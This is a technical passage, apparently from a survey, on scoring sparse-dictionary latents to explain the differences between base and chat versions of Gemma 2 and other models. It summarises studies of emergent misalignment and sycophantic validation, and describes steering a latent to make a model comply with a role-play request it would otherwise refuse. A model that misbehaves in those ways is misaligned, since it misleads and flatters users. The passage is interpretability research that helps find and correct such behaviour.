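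Ma and colleagues suggest why sparse dictionaries might favour such cues. In their simplified model, an activation contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a component that varies with how the reasoning is phrased. An L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each coefficient and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.1 and the varying component has length 1, spreading the component over four directions gives coefficients of about 0.5, most of which remain nonzero. Spreading it over 2,500 directions gives coefficients of about 0.02, and nearly all become zero. The cue occupies a single direction, and its coefficient remains nonzero in both cases. The calculation assumes a perfect dictionary, so it shows only that the penalty alone can make a dictionary favour such cues.

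The same mistake is easy to make with high-KL tokens, because many of them come at the start of sentences or next to formatting marks. A latent that detects full stops will then be enriched among them even if it has nothing to do with the change between the models. One control is to compare the latent's activation on full stops after which the models diverge with its activation on full stops after which they agree. The analyst can also paste the words that most activate the latent into text where the models agree. If the latent fires and the KL stays low, the latent alone doesn't explain the divergence.

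### Detecting an input and driving an output

An activity score uses only the dictionary's encoder. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE's encoder as the part that detects and its decoder as the part that generates. Activations show when a latent responds, but its effect on the output depends on its decoder vector and on how later layers process that vector.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured latents' input and output roles separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They projected each latent's decoder vector onto the model's vocabulary and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. A latent's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they boosted the latent while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable the best-ranked of the 20 tokens became.

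In a test of 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Boosting it moderately did not make the model write "primary", and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had come just before. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it produced coherent sentences about hair.

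High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third, with both low in between. This matters for model diffing because Minder and colleagues and Aranguri and colleagues both use layer 13 of 26, where output scores are still low. Latents there can still affect the output through later layers, but the output score measures only how strongly a latent directly promotes its own top words.

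Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, compared activity with effect more directly. They gave Gemma 2 9B Instruct reading-comprehension questions that it normally answers correctly, and ranked the latents of a layer-9 SAE both by mean activation over the input and by activation multiplied by the gradient of the output. They then set the top latents to zero on every token and counted how many answers still matched exactly.

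| Latents set to zero | Exact matches, ranked by mean activation | Exact matches, ranked by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Activity is clearly informative, since removing the ten lowest-ranked latents left more than 98% of the answers intact under either ranking. But the answer did not depend on most of the ten most active latents. The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because they measure sensitivity of the same output that the test scores. It also ranks activity by a plain mean, which favours latents that are always on, so an enrichment ratio might have done better. Finally, it tests which latents one model's answer depends on, whereas a diff ranking needs to find the latents that make two models' answers differ.

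### When the latent fires before the models diverge

Both scores assume that the responsible latent is active at the position where the predictions differ, but it may have fired much earlier. Attention carries information forward, so a latent that fires on "bomb" in the user's question can change the model's predictions many tokens later without being active there. The scores then attribute the difference to whichever latents are active at the later position.

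A steering experiment by Minder and colleagues shows this. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B "How do I make cheese?" and added a latent's direction while the model processed the input, but not while it generated the answer. With the harmful-instructions latent, the model began by saying it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. With a latent for stereotyped content, at five times the strength, it began with a warning about stereotypes. In both cases it went on to discuss cheese-making.

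In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents (about 54 of 134) fire mainly on template tokens. Template tokens account for 93% of the activations of a latent that responds to requests for detailed information, 68% for one that responds to jokes, and 27% for the harmful-instructions latent. A request for detail affects the whole answer, but a score that uses only activations from one token back can connect the detailed-information latent to little more than the answer's first word.

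To measure how much template tokens matter, the team again passed the base model's layer-13 activations through the rest of the chat model, this time substituting the chat model's own activations on those tokens. The remaining KL averaged 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens, where divergence is concentrated. This substitution reduced KL as much as, or slightly more than, adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 candidate latents at every position. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding that half had reduced KL on the early tokens by 50%. The few template tokens, which carry no content of their own, therefore account for roughly half of the early divergence.

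The experiment transfers the whole activation, including the reconstruction error, so it does not show that the template latents are responsible. Considerable KL also remains, so the transfer does not account for the whole divergence. Part of the effect may be specific to comparing a base model with a chat model, because the base model has had little or no training on chat templates. Two checkpoints of the same chat model would both have been trained on the template, so the effect might be smaller.

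The text used to train the dictionary also matters, because a ranking can't recover a chat-template latent that the dictionary never learned. Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder on the same pair of models without the chat template, and found fewer chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues think the missing template may be one reason, along with the smaller dictionary.

### Looking further back

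The obvious remedy is to give credit for activity anywhere in the last $w$ tokens before a divergence:

$$S_j^{(w)}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t\,\max_{t-w<s\le t} f_j(s).$$

With $w=1$ this is the original sum. Suppose a latent fires with strength 6 on the last template token before the answer and nowhere else, and the KL is 2.0 when the models predict the answer's first token, 1.0 for the fifth, 1.5 for the fortieth and zero elsewhere. The latent scores 12 with $w=1$, 18 with $w=5$ and 27 if the window reaches back to the start of the conversation.

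A wider window also gives credit to more latents that are unrelated to the divergence. A latent that fires at random on 2% of tokens will be active in 64% of 50-token windows, so it starts to look like a latent that is always on. The window should never extend forwards. Minder and colleagues found a latent that fires after the model has refused a request, with 97% of its activations on template tokens. It would score well in an average over whole conversations that contain refusals, even though it fires too late to have caused them.

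The widest option treats each conversation as one observation. The analyst sums the KL over the answer, takes each latent's highest activation in the prompt, and checks which latents are more active in the conversations with the most divergence. Aranguri and colleagues also sum the KL over whole responses, but they score latents by gradients, so their results don't show whether activity would be enough. Whole-prompt scoring doesn't depend on where in the prompt a latent fired, but it leaves far less data. A thousand conversations of 300 tokens contain 300,000 positions and give only a thousand observations. It is also hard to separate what changed between the models from the topic of the conversation. If the models differ most on dangerous requests, every latent for weapons or poisons will rank high.

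Pairs of nearly identical prompts reduce this confusion. Minder and colleagues used such pairs to check what individual latents respond to. One latent reached 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", and another reached 100.6 on a request to summarise a paragraph but 16.7 on a request to critique it. An analyst could rank latents by how much their activation rises on the prompt where the models' answers diverge more. The activations of latents for the shared topic would largely cancel out. But writing the pairs requires a guess about what changed, so this works better for following up a suspicion than for finding an unexpected change.

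## Scoring latents by their effect on the divergence

A latent can get a high activity score just by being active where the two models' outputs diverge, even if it doesn't contribute to the divergence. An analyst could test for an effect by changing one latent at a time and checking whether the divergence shrinks. This would take one run of the model per latent, or about 18,000 runs for a single position in the diff-SAE that Aranguri, Drori and Nanda trained. *SAE on activation differences* instead computes a first-order estimate of every latent's effect at once, using one backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training.

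### The slope of the KL along each latent

The method works on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layer 13 of 26:

1. Pick a token with a high KL, and give both models the text before it.
2. For each latent, add a small multiple $\lambda$ of its decoder vector $d_j$ to the base model's layer-13 output, and compute how fast the KL changes.
3. Take the latent with the most negative rate of change.

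In symbols, the score is

$$G_j=\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{earlier}}_{\lambda,j}\,\|\,p^{\text{later}}\big)\Big|_{\lambda=0}=\sum_s g_s\cdot d_j,$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient of the KL with respect to the base model's activation at position $s$. The backward pass produces all the $g_s$, and the rest is a dot product per latent. A negative score means that adding a little of the latent brings the base model's prediction closer to the chat model's.

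The intervention adds the vector to the layer's whole output, so the sum runs over every position in the context. The gradient passes back through attention, so the score can include a direction's effect at a template token or at a word in the user's question. To include effects at these earlier tokens, an activity score needs a look-back window whose width the analyst has to guess.

Aranguri and colleagues applied the method to the refusal in which the chat model wrote "you" and the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. When they steered the base model with the top-scoring latent, it predicted "you" with a probability of 0.9, and the KL divergence between the two models fell by 50%.

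The KL fell by only half, which is a little surprising. If the chat model had also given "you" a probability of about 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 had stayed on the quotation mark, the KL would have fallen by more than 90%. Most likely, the chat model gave "you" a lower probability than the steered base model did, so the steering overshot. This can happen because the slope at $\lambda=0$ gives the direction to steer but doesn't show how far.

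The score also depends on the base model's later layers. Suppose training left a direction at layer 13 unchanged but made layers 14 to 26 respond to it. Adding the direction to the base model would then have little effect, and the latent would rank low even though the chat model relies on it.

### KL dashboards

The same scores can answer the opposite question: given a latent, where does it matter? A KL dashboard, as Aranguri and colleagues call it, collects the high-KL tokens at which the latent has one of the three most negative scores. For each of these positions it lists the vocabulary tokens $v$ that the chat model raised most, by the size of

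$$p^{\text{later}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p^{\text{later}}(v)}{p^{\text{earlier}}(v)},$$

and those that it lowered most, by the size of

$$p^{\text{earlier}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p^{\text{earlier}}(v)}{p^{\text{later}}(v)}.$$

These quantities depend on both a token's probability and how much that probability changed. A token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1 scores 0.46 on the first formula, while one that rises from 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.24. A separate column shows each model's most likely token.

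On one latent's dashboard, "concerns" was the most lowered token in three contexts. This suggested that the latent makes the chat model's language more positive, partly by suppressing that word. To test this, the researchers built a hybrid that uses the base model's weights up to layer 13 and the chat model's after that. They gave it a greeting and a partial reply that ended after offering help with any questions. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the latent at layer 13 reduced this to 2%, and the hybrid wrote "you have" in 40% of samples, "you might" in 18% and "you may" in 10%.

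The hybrid suits this test because its later layers are the chat model's, so any difference from the chat model must come from the layer-13 activations that the dictionary describes. Comparing the latent with others at the same steering strength would strengthen the result, since steering strongly in an unrelated direction might also disturb a stock phrase. Still, the dashboard led to a specific prediction that held. The latent's most active passages alone might not have suggested it, because they show where the latent is active but not which words it makes less likely.

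The other two examples start from a behaviour. For role-play, the researchers wrote a few prompts, such as one asking an aristocrat to describe driving a car, and computed each latent's score for the KL summed over the chat model's whole response. Subtracting the lowest-scoring latent removed the role-play from the chat model's answers, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request that it would otherwise have refused. The researchers did the same with questions that have no good answer, such as which religion is best, and the top latent made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

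Both latents do what one would expect from the prompts, which shows that the score can find a latent for a behaviour the analyst already has in mind. These examples don't show whether it could also find an unsuspected behaviour from a mixed set of prompts, which is a harder question. The work took two weeks, and Aranguri and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

### Latents that could close the gap and latents that do

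$G_j$ is a plain gradient, although the post calls it an attribution. The formula doesn't include the latent's activation $f_j$, so a latent can rank first without being active anywhere in the text. Such a latent would work just as well for steering the base model towards "you".

To measure what a latent actually contributed, multiply the gradient by the activation:

$$A_j=\sum_s f_j(s)\,\big(g_s\cdot d_j\big).$$

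A diff-SAE makes this easy to interpret. Its latents, together with its bias and the reconstruction error $e_s$, add up to the difference between the two models' activations. Moving the base model's activations all the way to the chat model's therefore changes the KL, to first order, by

$$\sum_s g_s\cdot\Delta_s=\sum_j A_j+\sum_s g_s\cdot b+\sum_s g_s\cdot e_s.$$

Each latent gets a share of the estimated change, and so do the bias and the error. If the error's share is large, the dictionary doesn't capture something that matters at this token, and no ranking of its latents will recover it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, scored the reconstruction error the same way in a single model, Pythia-70M. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, even though the errors of their SAEs accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance. For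 a crosscoder, the analyst replaces $d_j$ with $d_j^{\text{later}}-d_j^{\text{earlier}}$.

Three invented latents, each active at one position, show how far the rankings can diverge.

| | Activation | Gradient along the decoder vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Latent B | 4 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Latent C | 10 | −0.01 | −0.1 |

Ranking by activity puts latent C first, ranking by the gradient puts A first, and ranking by their product puts B first. Unlike the gradient alone, the product doesn't depend on a latent's arbitrary scale.

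The gradient is still useful for choosing latents to steer with. Arad and colleagues tested a similar measure, their output score, on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Like the gradient, the output score measures what a latent could do, whether or not it is active. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the average steering score was 0.293 with all latents and rose to 0.546 once they dropped the latents with an output score below 0.1. So a gradient ranking is a fairly good way to find what to add to the earlier model to make it behave like the later one, but a score for listing what training changed should include the activation.

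### OpenAI's comparison of attribution and activation differences

The best test of attribution against activity is OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), which looks for the latents that make a model misbehave. It starts from an earlier OpenAI method, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). That method runs an ordinary SAE on a model before and after fine-tuning, ranks latents by how much their average activation rose, and steers with the top ones to see which affect behaviour. Steering is slow, so Wang and colleagues tried only the top 1,000 of 2.1 million latents. A latent that drives the behaviour without becoming much more active would never be tested.

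Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead took one model and a set of prompts to which it sometimes responds well and sometimes badly. For each prompt they sampled a completion of each kind. Let $L$ be the model's log-loss on a completion, $a_t$ its activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $g_t$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$, and $\bar a$ the average activation over a large range of prompts. The attribution of latent $i$ is

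$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

The attribution estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along $d_i$ returned to its average. It is large and positive when the direction makes the completion more likely and is unusually strong in the prompt. The researchers averaged the attribution over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the value for the good completion from the value for the bad one, and averaged the differences over pairs. The subtraction cancels out the attributions of latents that only help the model write fluent English.

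For simplicity, the researchers' formula uses the activation's projection on the decoder vector instead of the SAE's encoder. A latent that the encoder leaves at zero can therefore still get a score if active latents point partly in its direction.

The first case study used 35 pairs of completions and examined a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned much more broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The second used 148 pairs and examined a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In each study, the researchers made two lists, one of the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference and one of the 100 whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one. They then steered with every latent on either list, away from the bad behaviour in the misbehaving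 model and towards it in the well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the results of the emergent-misalignment study.

In both studies, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour, and its average change was larger. The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. It responds to emotionally charged political writing, and adding it makes the model provocative and aggressive. It also had the strongest effect on the bad behaviour of any latent on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% in the first study and undesirable validation by 40% in the second.

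The result favours attribution, but the attribution step used completions already sorted into good and bad, whereas the activation list came from comparing two models without that information. A closer test would rank latents by how their activations differ between good and bad completions. Activation ranking can also find important latents. In the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, the latent with the strongest control over misalignment, which they call the toxic persona, ranked tenth of 2.1 million by average activation increase, so a shortlist of a hundred would have included it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many behaviours at once.

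More importantly for a KL ranking, the attribution here compares completions from one model. No second model enters the formula. The mathematics is close, though. With the later model first,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{later}}\,\|\,p^{\text{earlier}})=-\sum_v p^{\text{later}}(v)\ln p^{\text{earlier}}(v)-H(p^{\text{later}}),$$

and the entropy $H(p^{\text{later}})$ stays fixed when the analyst changes the earlier model's activations. The gradient of this KL is therefore the gradient of the earlier model's log-loss, averaged over the tokens that the later model might write next.

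A KL ranking does not contrast good completions with bad ones, so it counts every difference between the models, including formatting habits such as the dollar signs and headings in the examples from Kempf and colleagues. OpenAI's method removes most of these incidental differences by subtracting two answers to the same prompt, but someone must first decide which behaviour to look for.

The two methods also differ in which model wrote the text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise computing attribution on completions that the model itself sampled, because the aim is to explain what it did. Aranguri and colleagues compute gradients in the base model on text written by the chat model, which suits the question of what would make the base model write the same answer. To explain the chat model's own behaviour, an analyst could compute the gradient in the chat model and look for latents whose removal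 would bring its prediction closer to the base model's.

### Where a large divergence has a small gradient

A gradient measures the slope at one point, and the slope can be nearly flat where the divergence is largest. Two tokens are enough to show it. Let the later model give "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, and let the earlier model give it $q$. A latent acts on the earlier model by changing the logit $z=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The logit that matches the later model is $\ln 9\approx 2.20$, and the slopes of the two KL divergences are

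$$\frac{d}{dz}\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{earlier}}\,\|\,p^{\text{later}})=q(1-q)\,(z-\ln 9),\qquad \frac{d}{dz}\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{later}}\,\|\,p^{\text{earlier}})=q-0.9.$$

| Earlier model's probability of "Sorry" | KL, earlier model first | Its slope | KL, later model first | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.29 | −0.009 | 5.89 | −0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.22 | −0.067 | 3.82 | −0.89 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | −0.64 | 0.79 | −0.60 |

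With the earlier model first in the KL, the order Aranguri and colleagues use, lowering that model's probability $q$ from 0.3 to 0.01 doubles the KL but cuts its slope to about a tenth. The slope shrinks because of the factor $q(1-q)$. When the earlier model is almost certain of something else, a small change in the logit barely moves any probability, which is called saturation.

Saturation occurs in the refusal example. The base model gave the quotation mark a probability of 0.99, so "you" had at most 0.01, but the method still found a latent that worked. The reason is easiest to see with two tokens, where each latent's slope is the slope in the table multiplied by the latent's effect on the logit. Saturation therefore shrinks every latent's score at that position by the same factor, which preserves their order. With a whole vocabulary the order can change, but probably less than the size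 of the scores does.

Saturation distorts the results more when the analyst sums scores over many tokens, as in the search for the role-play and uncertainty latents. A latent that raises the logit of "Sorry" by one unit scores 0.64 where the KL is 1.03, but only 0.067 where the KL is 2.22. The sum therefore gives more weight to positions where the two models partly agree, while the positions with the most confident reversals contribute little.

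Putting the later model first removes this problem at the output. Over a whole vocabulary, the slope with respect to each token's logit is the earlier model's probability minus the later model's, which is large whenever the two disagree strongly. However, this slope overestimates the fall in KL instead. Moving a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 requires its logit to rise by 6.79, so the predicted fall is $0.89\times 6.79$, or 6.04, but the KL is only 3.82 to begin with. With the earlier model first, the same calculation gives a fall of 0.46 from 0.01, where the true fall is 2.22, and a fall of 1.95 from 0.3, where the true fall is 1.03. The earlier-first slope can therefore err in either direction, which makes its sums hard to trust.

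Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the KL between a model and an unaltered copy of itself is zero, its minimum, so every gradient there is also zero. An analyst who removes latents from the later model and compares the result with the original later model will run into this problem. Comparing the altered model with the earlier model instead avoids it at tokens where the two models disagree, which by definition include the high-KL tokens.

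Parts of a network other than the output can also saturate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which a quantity rises by 0.993 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input makes the feature look almost irrelevant. Components between layer 13 and the output can saturate in the same way, whichever model comes first in the KL.

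### Averaging the gradient along a path

The standard remedy is integrated gradients. Instead of taking the slope at the starting point, the analyst moves the earlier model's activations towards the later model's in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, and uses the average:

$$A_j^{\text{IG}}=\sum_s f_j(s)\;d_j\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_s\big(h^{\text{earlier}}+\alpha_n\Delta\big),$$

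where the $\alpha_n$ are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. In the two-token example, the logit travels from −4.60 to 2.20. The slope starts at −0.067, reaches about −0.64 when the probability of "Sorry" is around 0.3, and returns to zero where the models agree. Its average over ten evenly spaced points is −0.328. Multiplied by the distance of 6.79, that gives a fall of 2.23, against a true value of 2.22.

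This accuracy requires one backward pass per step. Marks and colleagues used ten steps and note that latents can share passes as long as none of them feeds into another. Latents in a single-layer dictionary meet this condition, so a diff-SAE with 18,000 latents needs ten backward passes per text instead of one.

When all the latents move together, their shares, plus those of the bias and the error, add up to the total change. But each latent's share is then not exactly the effect of adding that latent alone. To measure that effect, the analyst has to move one latent at a time, which brings back the computation that gradients were supposed to avoid. In a real pair of models, the total also falls short of the full KL, because the earlier model's later layers remain in place at the end of the path, so the estimate leaves out whatever training changed in those layers.

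The remedy matters more in some layers and models than in others. Marks and colleagues found that the one-point estimate was accurate for most latents in Pythia-70M but too low in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients helped significantly. That is mildly reassuring for work at layer 13 of 26. Syed and colleagues scored the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation, and their estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the effects they measured by patching. The estimates still recovered the known set of important connections about as well as slower methods did, so gradient estimates can produce a decent ranking even when they are individually inaccurate.

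The worst result comes from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which trained a two-layer transformer from five random starting points. In three of the five runs, the one-point estimate correlated negatively with the measured effect of replacing a component with its average (−0.22, −0.19 and −0.63). The paper recommends integrated gradients as the default for fully trained models. Its version moves one component at a time, so the only error in the estimate comes from the size of the steps. The result shows that a one-point ranking can be worse than a random one, although a tiny network trained on an exact algorithm may be far more saturated than a language model.

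Integrated gradients can waste steps on flat stretches of the path. In the two-token example, the two points at each end contribute only 14% of the total. *EAP-GP* (2025) bends the path to avoid flat regions, using the gradient to choose each next point.

Another option is to learn the ranking. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a score for every component over thousands of training steps. At each step they draw a random number $k$, largely keep the $k$ highest-scoring components as they are, and blend the others towards their values on a different input. They then adjust the scores to preserve the model's original answer. One set of tests used SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B as the components, on tasks such as arithmetic and subject–verb agreement. The learned scores did best on the main measure for every type of component. On a measure that rewards small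 sets of components, which is more relevant to making a shortlist, integrated gradients came close and sometimes did better. These tasks have one right answer and involve one model. For two versions of a model, the same training could produce an order for adding diff latents to the earlier version that reduces the KL fastest.

### Scoring a latent in each version separately

A gradient in the earlier model misses latents that matter only because later layers changed. Bayazit and colleagues, in their study of pretraining checkpoints, avoid this by estimating each crosscoder latent's effect in every checkpoint separately. For a sentence with one correct and one wrong next word, they measure

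$$m=\ln p(\text{wrong})-\ln p(\text{correct}),$$

and use integrated gradients to estimate how much $m$ would change if the latent's activation were zero. With $\mathrm{IE}_j$ for this effect, their score for two checkpoints is

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_j=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_j^{\text{later}}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_j^{\text{earlier}}|+|\mathrm{IE}_j^{\text{later}}|}.$$

The score ranges from 0, for a latent that affects only the earlier checkpoint, to 1, for one that affects only the later checkpoint. The estimate for each checkpoint depends on that checkpoint's own later layers, so a latent with identical decoder vectors in both checkpoints can still score close to 1.

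With three checkpoints, each latent gets three shares that sum to one. In Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, a latent that detects prepositions has shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so almost all of its effect on verb agreement is in the final model. A latent for the noun "woman" has shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. Its influence apparently fell and then partly recovered. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown this.

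The absolute values in the formula discard the sign of each effect, so a latent that helps the earlier checkpoint choose the right verb and pushes the later one equally hard towards the wrong verb scores 0.5, the same as one whose effect didn't change. The ratio can also be extreme for latents with hardly any effect in either checkpoint, so Bayazit and colleagues look only at those with the largest effects. They also caution that integrated gradients don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship, though earlier work found that the estimates correlate strongly with the results of direct interventions.

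## Checking a shortlist by patching activations

Testing thousands of latents one at a time is slow, but testing a shortlist as a group takes only one extra run per text. The analyst adds the group's contribution to the earlier model's activations and measures how much closer the output comes to the later model's. Minder and colleagues used this test on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Running it on the whole dictionary gives a rough upper limit on how much of the output difference a ranking of latents could explain.

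### The protocol and its baselines

The test has four steps:

1. Feed the same conversation to both models, record their layer-13 activations and compute the latents' activations from them.
2. At every position, start from the base model's activation and replace each chosen latent's base-side contribution with its chat-side contribution.
3. Pass the result through the chat model's remaining layers.
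4. Compute the KL between this output and the chat model's normal output.

For a set $S$ of crosscoder latents, the patched activation and its score are

$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{earlier}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S} f_j(x)\,\big(d_j^{\text{later}}-d_j^{\text{earlier}}\big),\qquad D_S=\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{later}}_{h_S}\,\|\,p^{\text{later}}\big),$$

where $p^{\text{later}}_{h_S}$ is the chat model's next-token distribution when $h_S$ replaces its own layer-13 activation. A chat-only latent has almost no base-side vector, so for these latents the formula simply adds the chat-side contribution. For a diff-SAE, the bracket becomes the single decoder vector $d_j$.

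With no latents patched, this is the same hybrid that *SAE on activation differences* used to test the latent that suppresses "concerns". As in that test, any remaining KL must come from the layer-13 activations.

Minder and colleagues compare each set with three baselines. Here $\varepsilon = h-\hat h$ is the reconstruction error in each model.

| Baseline | Activation passed to the chat model's later layers | What it measures |
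|---|---|---|
| None | $h^{\text{earlier}}$ | The gap to be closed |
| All | $\hat h^{\text{later}}+\varepsilon^{\text{earlier}}$ | How much of the gap the dictionary closes |
| Error | $\hat h^{\text{earlier}}+\varepsilon^{\text{later}}$ | How much of the gap the reconstruction error closes |

The share of the KL that a set recovers is $R_S=1-D_S/D_{\text{None}}$. If the KL is 0.5 nats with nothing patched and 0.3 with the shortlist patched, the shortlist recovers 40%.

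Minder and colleagues describe All as the case where $S$ contains every latent, but their formula for All also transfers the difference between the two decoder biases, which the sum over latents leaves out. If training shifted every activation by the same amount, an analyst using All would credit the dictionary with a change that no latent represents. The analyst can check for this by patching the biases alone.

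They also describe All as the lowest KL the crosscoder can theoretically reach. But if some latents push the output away from the chat model's, a well-chosen subset could reach a lower KL than the full set, so All is an approximate lower bound on the KL.

### How much the crosscoder recovers

Minder and colleagues ran the test on 512 chat interactions. Patching all the latents removed 59% of the KL over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens. Patching only the reconstruction error removed slightly more over full responses but much less over those early tokens.

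The crosscoder thus does best where the two models diverge most, plausibly because many of its chat-only latents detect the kind of request, such as a harmful question or a request for a summary, which largely determines how an answer opens. This is encouraging for a ranking based on high-KL tokens, since many of them come early. Further into the answer, the dictionary does not capture a large part of the difference. Minder and colleagues list this as a limitation, even for the BatchTopK crosscoder.

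The team repeated the test with their L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations in which other models wrote the answers. The results were qualitatively similar, so the pattern does not depend on text written by the chat version of Gemma.

The usual measures of dictionary quality don't reveal this gap. On validation data, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88% of the variance in the base model's activations and 87% in the chat model's. The crosscoder in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* explained less variance but had a "loss recovered" of 95%, meaning that replacing a model's activations with the reconstruction avoided 95% of the increase in loss that setting them to zero would have caused. But zeroing a whole layer is an easy baseline to beat, and a crosscoder can reconstruct each model's activations well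 without reconstructing the difference between them well.

The error in the difference is $\varepsilon^{\text{later}}-\varepsilon^{\text{earlier}}$. If both reconstructions are too low by 3 along some direction, the errors cancel and the difference is exactly right. If one is too low by 3 and the other too high by 3, the difference is wrong by 6. The crosscoder's training loss is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the size of each model's error.

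### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Over full responses, the latents recover 59% and the error recovers slightly more, so the two shares sum to over 100%. This happens because KL does not fall in proportion to how far the logits move. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, and the unpatched hybrid gives it 0.1. The KL is 1.76 nats. If the latents and the error each move the logit halfway to the chat model's value, either one alone brings the probability to 0.5 and the KL to 0.51. Each then recovers 71%, and the two shares sum to 142%.

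A recovery of 60% therefore does not mean that only 40% of the difference is missing from the dictionary. A fairer figure averages what the latents recover when the analyst patches them first with what they add when the error is already in place:

$$\text{latents' share}=\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{All}}+1-R_{\text{Error}}\big).$$

This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result between contributors. In the "Sorry" example, it gives the latents and the error 50% each. The error's share is a reasonable measure of how much of the layer-13 difference the dictionary leaves unexplained, and computing it requires only the two runs the baselines already need.

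### Crosscoder against diff-SAE

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, ran the same test on several kinds of dictionary for the same two models. The crosscoder and its reconstruction error each recovered 60% of the KL. The diff-SAE recovered 88%, while its reconstruction error recovered only 30%. By the averaged measure, the crosscoder's latents account for 50% of the gap and the diff-SAE's latents for 79%.

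They also tried patching only the latents that appear specific to the chat model. They measured specificity with Latent Scaling, which uses least squares to fit each latent's contribution to each model's activations. The ratio $\nu$ of the base model's coefficient to the chat model's is near 0 for latents specific to the chat model and near 1 for those equally present in both. The comparison included a chat-SAE, an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model alone.

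| Dictionary | Latents with $\nu<0.3$ | Latents with $\nu<0.6$ | All latents | Error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | About 10–20% | About 10–20% | 60% | 60% |
| Chat-SAE | About 10–20% | About 10–20% | Not given | Not given |
| Diff-SAE | Over 40% | Up to 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Small diff-SAE (2,304 latents) | 37% | 55% | 82% | Not given |

The diff-SAE has many more latents below each threshold than the other dictionaries, but this is unlikely to explain its advantage. Dumas and colleagues also trained smaller diff-SAEs, down to 2,304 latents, one for each coordinate of the activation, and even the smallest recovered far more than the crosscoder. It can't have had many more latents below the threshold, since Minder and colleagues counted 2,035 below 0.6 in their BatchTopK crosscoder on a closely related measure.

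Both kinds of dictionary use about 100 active latents per token, but only the diff-SAE can use them all to represent the difference between the models, and the control doesn't correct for this. This is a real advantage of the architecture. However, the diff-SAE's 88% is the combined effect of about 100 latents on each token, and a shortlist of ten could recover much less.

A shortlist of only exclusive latents would miss most of what the crosscoder explains. In the crosscoder's row, the full set recovers 60%, but the latents below 0.6 recover at most about 20%. Much of the recovery must therefore come from latents present in both models whose decoder vectors differ somewhat, or from the biases.

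These results cover one pair of models at one layer. After narrower fine-tuning, the gap between the two architectures could be larger or smaller.

### When no latent explains a high-KL token

Every ranking puts some latent first, even at a token where no latent matters. The scores alone don't show this problem, because a latent with a gradient score of −0.02 can rank first in the dictionary and still account for almost none of the divergence. The analyst can detect it by patching and checking the recovery at individual tokens. An average recovery of 60% could mean that the dictionary explains 60% of the KL at every token, or that it explains some tokens completely and others not at all.

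Three invented tokens show the possibilities. All values are in nats.

| | KL between the original models | None | All | Shortlist of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
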